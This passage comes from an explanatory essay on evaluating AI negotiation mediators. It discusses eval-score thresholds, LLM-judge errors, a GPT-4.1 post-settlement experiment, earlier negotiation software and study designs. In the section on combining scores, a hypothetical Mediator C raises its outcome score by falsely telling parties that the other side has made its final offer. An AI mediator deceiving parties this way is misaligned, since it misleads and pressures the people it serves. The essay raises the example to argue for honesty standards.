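*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this reasoning to products built on language models. In a worked example, a developer has records of 200 past changes to a customer-support system, and the evaluation score's true movements explain 60% of the variation in real results. If she accepts at most a 10% risk of being wrong, she can release a change without a live test when the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, and drop it when the score falls by at least 3.02. These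 thresholds settle only about a fifth of changes, and the rest still need a live test, even though the example assumes a far stronger link between score and results than researchers have established between a mediator's conduct and outcomes.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Changes in the score explained about 2% of the variation in clicks, so a headline's score would have had to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale to justify skipping the live test. Both measures were fairly precise, so measurement error wasn't the main problem. The score measured clarity, which isn't the same as appeal. An evaluator who uses a mediator's courtesy to predict whether people will keep their promises may be making a similar mistake.

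An LLM judge can even get the direction of a change wrong. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a new version of a system is two percentage points better than the old one, but the judge marks only 87% of its good answers as good, compared with 90% of the old version's. The new version then appears to be a quarter of a point worse, and collecting more transcripts would only make the developer more confident in that wrong result.

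### An AI that steps in after the deal

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by randomly varying the conversation and measuring the effect on the outcome. Yang and Nyarko randomized disclosure in their web-domain experiment, which tested what Raiffa called post-settlement settlement.

In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake and a small business owner wanted it. Of the 344 people, 319 reached an agreement and rated it. GPT-4.1 then interviewed people in the treatment group privately for three minutes each. It could see the agreement and the chat, but not the private instructions each person had received. The new terms it proposed took effect only if both people accepted them. Pairs in the control group kept their original deal. Yang and Nyarko call the AI an "information fiduciary", meaning it may receive someone's secrets but must not use them against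 that person.

Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 treatment pairs (87%). Satisfaction with the final agreement averaged 5.64 out of 7, which was 0.74 points higher than in the control group. People in the treatment group also rated the agreement's fairness 0.71 points higher and their satisfaction with the process 0.64 points higher.

The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It mostly added practical terms. Seventy proposals covered when and how the buyer would pay, and 65 covered how the seller would transfer the domain. Only 20 of the 158 pairs across both groups had included any terms besides the price in their own agreement.

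### Why disclosure is safer once the price is fixed

Before a deal, the other side may use what it learns to drive a harder bargain. A buyer who needs the domain for a launch next week will probably hide her deadline, because the seller could hold out for more money. Once they have a binding price, she can reveal the deadline without giving him a way to raise it. He can also admit that he would like a quick sale, and the AI can propose adding one to the agreement. If she dislikes the proposal, she still has the original deal.

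Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment on procurement auctions that supports this reasoning. Suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred, and that location was also the cheapest for them to serve. If they revealed this before the auction, competition could force them to pass on the savings. Bidders recommended the location 42% of the time when asked before the auction, while winning suppliers recommended it 94% of the time afterwards.

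The same procedure could help the polite jersey buyer and seller, who split the refund and left both reviews up. After the deal, the seller could tell the AI that the buyer's review is hurting his business. The AI could propose the deal that suits both of them better, with a full refund, the withdrawal of both reviews and an apology from the buyer. A biased AI might instead give the seller most of the gain, but the buyer would not have to accept less than the 42.5 points she got from the original deal.

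That protection depends on the first deal being secure. If the seller hasn't paid yet, he might threaten to break his promise unless she agrees to new terms, and anything she has revealed could help him. People who will negotiate again next year also have reason to keep some things private. The procedure can't help pairs who never reach a first deal, as happened with about half of those in Hale and Gratch's jersey disputes.

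### Earlier systems did much worse

Software has offered people this kind of second chance since the 1990s. Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell's *Using computers to realize joint gains in negotiations* (1997) describes one system that seemed to help during the negotiation. Of the 68 pairs using it, 29 found a deal that made good use of trades, compared with 4 of the 34 pairs who negotiated face to face or by email. The system's suggestions after the deal were less successful. *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises* (Cray and Kersten, 1999) studied a web-based system called Inspire, which showed people up to five alternatives to a deal that left value unclaimed. A later study of Inspire, which Yang and Nyarko summarise, had similar results.

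| System | Had a deal that could be improved | Tried to improve it | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangaswamy and Shell's system, 1997 | 14 pairs | 6 | 3 |
| Inspire, 1996–98 | 318 people | 66 | about 40 chose an efficient deal |
| Inspire, study published in 2016 | 163 pairs | 52 | 21 |

Cray and Kersten found it puzzling that so many people would turn down a risk-free chance to do better. Whether people tried did not depend on how friendly they thought their opponent was. Those who had exchanged more offers were more likely to keep negotiating, perhaps because they were used to the software or unhappy with what they had got.

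GPT-4.1 probably had much higher uptake partly because it asked about people's current preferences and spared them another negotiation. But the 87% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because the older studies calculated whether a new deal was better, while Yang and Nyarko recorded whether both people accepted it.

### What the experiment can't separate

Random assignment makes it likely that the whole procedure raised satisfaction, but the procedure changed several things at once. People could disclose information in private, an AI drafted the terms, and people had a second chance at the agreement. They also received three minutes of attention, which may be pleasant in itself.

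Disclosure seems to be only part of the explanation. Public recognition or promotion was the most common topic, coming up in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people whose answers on it were clear enough to classify plainly wanted it. The AI was told to suggest possible terms, so it probably raised the subject in many of these interviews. Payment dates and transfer arrangements are also fairly standard in a sale, and a competent lawyer might have added them without interviewing anyone.

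A larger experiment could add one ingredient at a time.

| Group | What happens after the first deal |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, and the deal stands |
| 2 | The two people may revise it themselves |
| 3 | An AI drafts new terms from the deal and the chat |
| 4 | An AI interviews each side privately, then drafts new terms |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of a second chance, comparing 2 and 3 the effect of the AI's drafting, and comparing 3 and 4 the effect of the interviews. People in group 3 should also chat with the AI for three minutes about something irrelevant, so that attention alone doesn't explain any difference between groups 3 and 4.

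The test also needs a better outcome measure. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that they had no points to measure what each agreement was worth. Satisfaction is a poor substitute because it was only weakly related to joint gains in Kong and colleagues' review. Acceptance is better evidence, but participants knew that their bonus depended on the quality of the whole agreement, and their instructions described the AI as looking for "win-win improvements". Some may have accepted because they trusted that description.

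The treatment group also knew about the AI before negotiating, which could have changed how they bargained. The comparison leaves out pairs who reached no agreement, so it would not show whether knowing about the AI changed how many pairs failed to agree.

### Combining the two scores

Even with better experiments, an evaluator will usually have a process score and an outcome score for each system and must decide how to use them. The easiest method is a weighted sum. Here are invented scores out of 100 for three AI mediators.

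| | Process | Outcome | Total if process counts for 50% | Total if process counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 69 |
| Mediator B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Mediator C | 50 | 88 | 69 | 76.6 |

Mediator A ranks first and Mediator C last when the weights are equal, and the order reverses when process counts for 30%. Lowering the weight on process from 43% to 39% is enough to reverse the whole ranking. Nobody has a principled reason to prefer one of those figures to the other, and a company selling Mediator C would have an incentive to suggest 39%.

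Weights can also be misleading because a score's effect on the ranking depends on how much it varies. If an LLM judge gives every mediator between 84 and 88 for process, the outcome score will decide the ranking even when the official weight is 50%. The more basic problem is that good results can make up for bad conduct. Suppose Mediator C did well partly by falsely telling people that the other side had made its final offer. A weighted sum would only deduct a few points for those lies.

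A better method is to set minimum standards of conduct, exclude the systems that fail them, and rank the rest by outcome. For a mediator, the standards should cover honesty, confidentiality and coercion. If C fails on honesty, B ranks first. An agent for one side should also meet standards of honesty and confidentiality, but the evaluator should rank it by what it gets for its principal.

Trade-off suggestions and active listening are techniques. They don't belong among the minimum standards, because a mediator that settles disputes well without them has done nothing wrong.

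Even with these standards, the evaluator has to decide how many breaches are too many, and she may miss some. If she checks 300 disputes and finds no breach, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 1,000 people misled or pressured each year in a marketplace with 100,000 annual disputes. She should therefore check both a random sample and hard cases, such as those where a lie would clearly help close the deal.

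Separate reporting means publishing each score and letting readers decide which matters most. How people felt they were treated may matter more to a family court than to a marketplace handling $30 refunds. But sellers can then advertise whichever score makes their product look best. It seems best to base the main result on minimum standards and an outcome ranking, and to publish the other scores alongside it, including how people felt. The evaluator should choose the main outcome measure before seeing any results.

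### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether a particular move causes better outcomes, researchers should randomly assign the move and not just the mediator. Otherwise they can't separate the effect of the move from the effects of everything else the mediator does, which was the problem with Hale and Gratch's study. A better study would use one model throughout and change only what it is permitted to do.

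| Group | May suggest trades | May interview each side privately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No mediator | No mediator |

Researchers could estimate the effect of trade-off suggestions by comparing groups 2 and 4 with groups 1 and 3, and the effect of private interviews by comparing groups 3 and 4 with groups 1 and 2. Each dispute in these four groups would count towards both estimates. The fifth group would show whether the mediator helped at all.

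In a simulation, researchers can run the same dispute with and without a mediator. Real people can have a dispute only once, so the closest substitute is to match disputes by the money at stake and the anger in the opening messages, then randomly assign the disputes in each matched set to have a mediator or not. This spreads the hard cases across both groups. In the disputes without a mediator, the model can privately mark where it would have sent a message, as Hale and Gratch's model did.

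Both parties should be people with their own money or interests at stake. An online marketplace would be a good place to start, because it has many small disputes and can check whether refunds went through. Family or tenancy disputes would be a more important but slower test.

Researchers should keep every dispute in the analysis, and in its assigned group, even if it ends in an impasse. They should value an impasse at what each side is left with, not at zero. They should also ask both sides what they want before and after the conversation, and follow up with every group after the same number of months.

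The study would have to be large. Suppose half of disputes would end in a lasting settlement without trade-off suggestions, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. They would need about 390 disputes with the suggestions and 390 without, plus the fifth group. If they could follow up only 60% of disputes, they would have to enroll about 1,300 instead of 780. That is many more than the 164 in Hale and Gratch's study, but a large marketplace could probably supply them quickly.

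Researchers should randomise only moves whose value is in real doubt. It would be wrong to have a mediator lie to half the parties to see whether lying raises the settlement rate, and the result wouldn't matter, since honesty is one of the minimum standards.

One disappointing result wouldn't prove that a process score is worthless. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports simulations of cancer screening trials in which the surrogate was valid by design. The trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but an effect on deaths only 37% of the time, so many would have wrongly suggested that the surrogate had failed. Similarly, if an AI mediator suggests more trades in a small study but the impasse rate doesn't clearly fall, the study could have been too small to detect a real effect.

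One good result wouldn't validate a whole process score either, because it would only show that one move helped in one kind of dispute. To trust the score for choosing mediators, researchers would have to repeat the test with many different changes and check that those that raised the score most also improved results most. The cancer researchers needed 8 to 22 trials for each of their analyses, and Schultzberg's simulations used 100 or more past changes.

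If a marketplace reached that point and began choosing mediators by process score, it would stop testing its choices against results and so stop collecting the evidence that justified using the score. Schultzberg proposes continuing to send a random share of those decisions to a live test. For mediators, that would mean occasionally assigning disputes at random to the old and new versions, even when the score clearly favours one, and checking months later which settlements had held.
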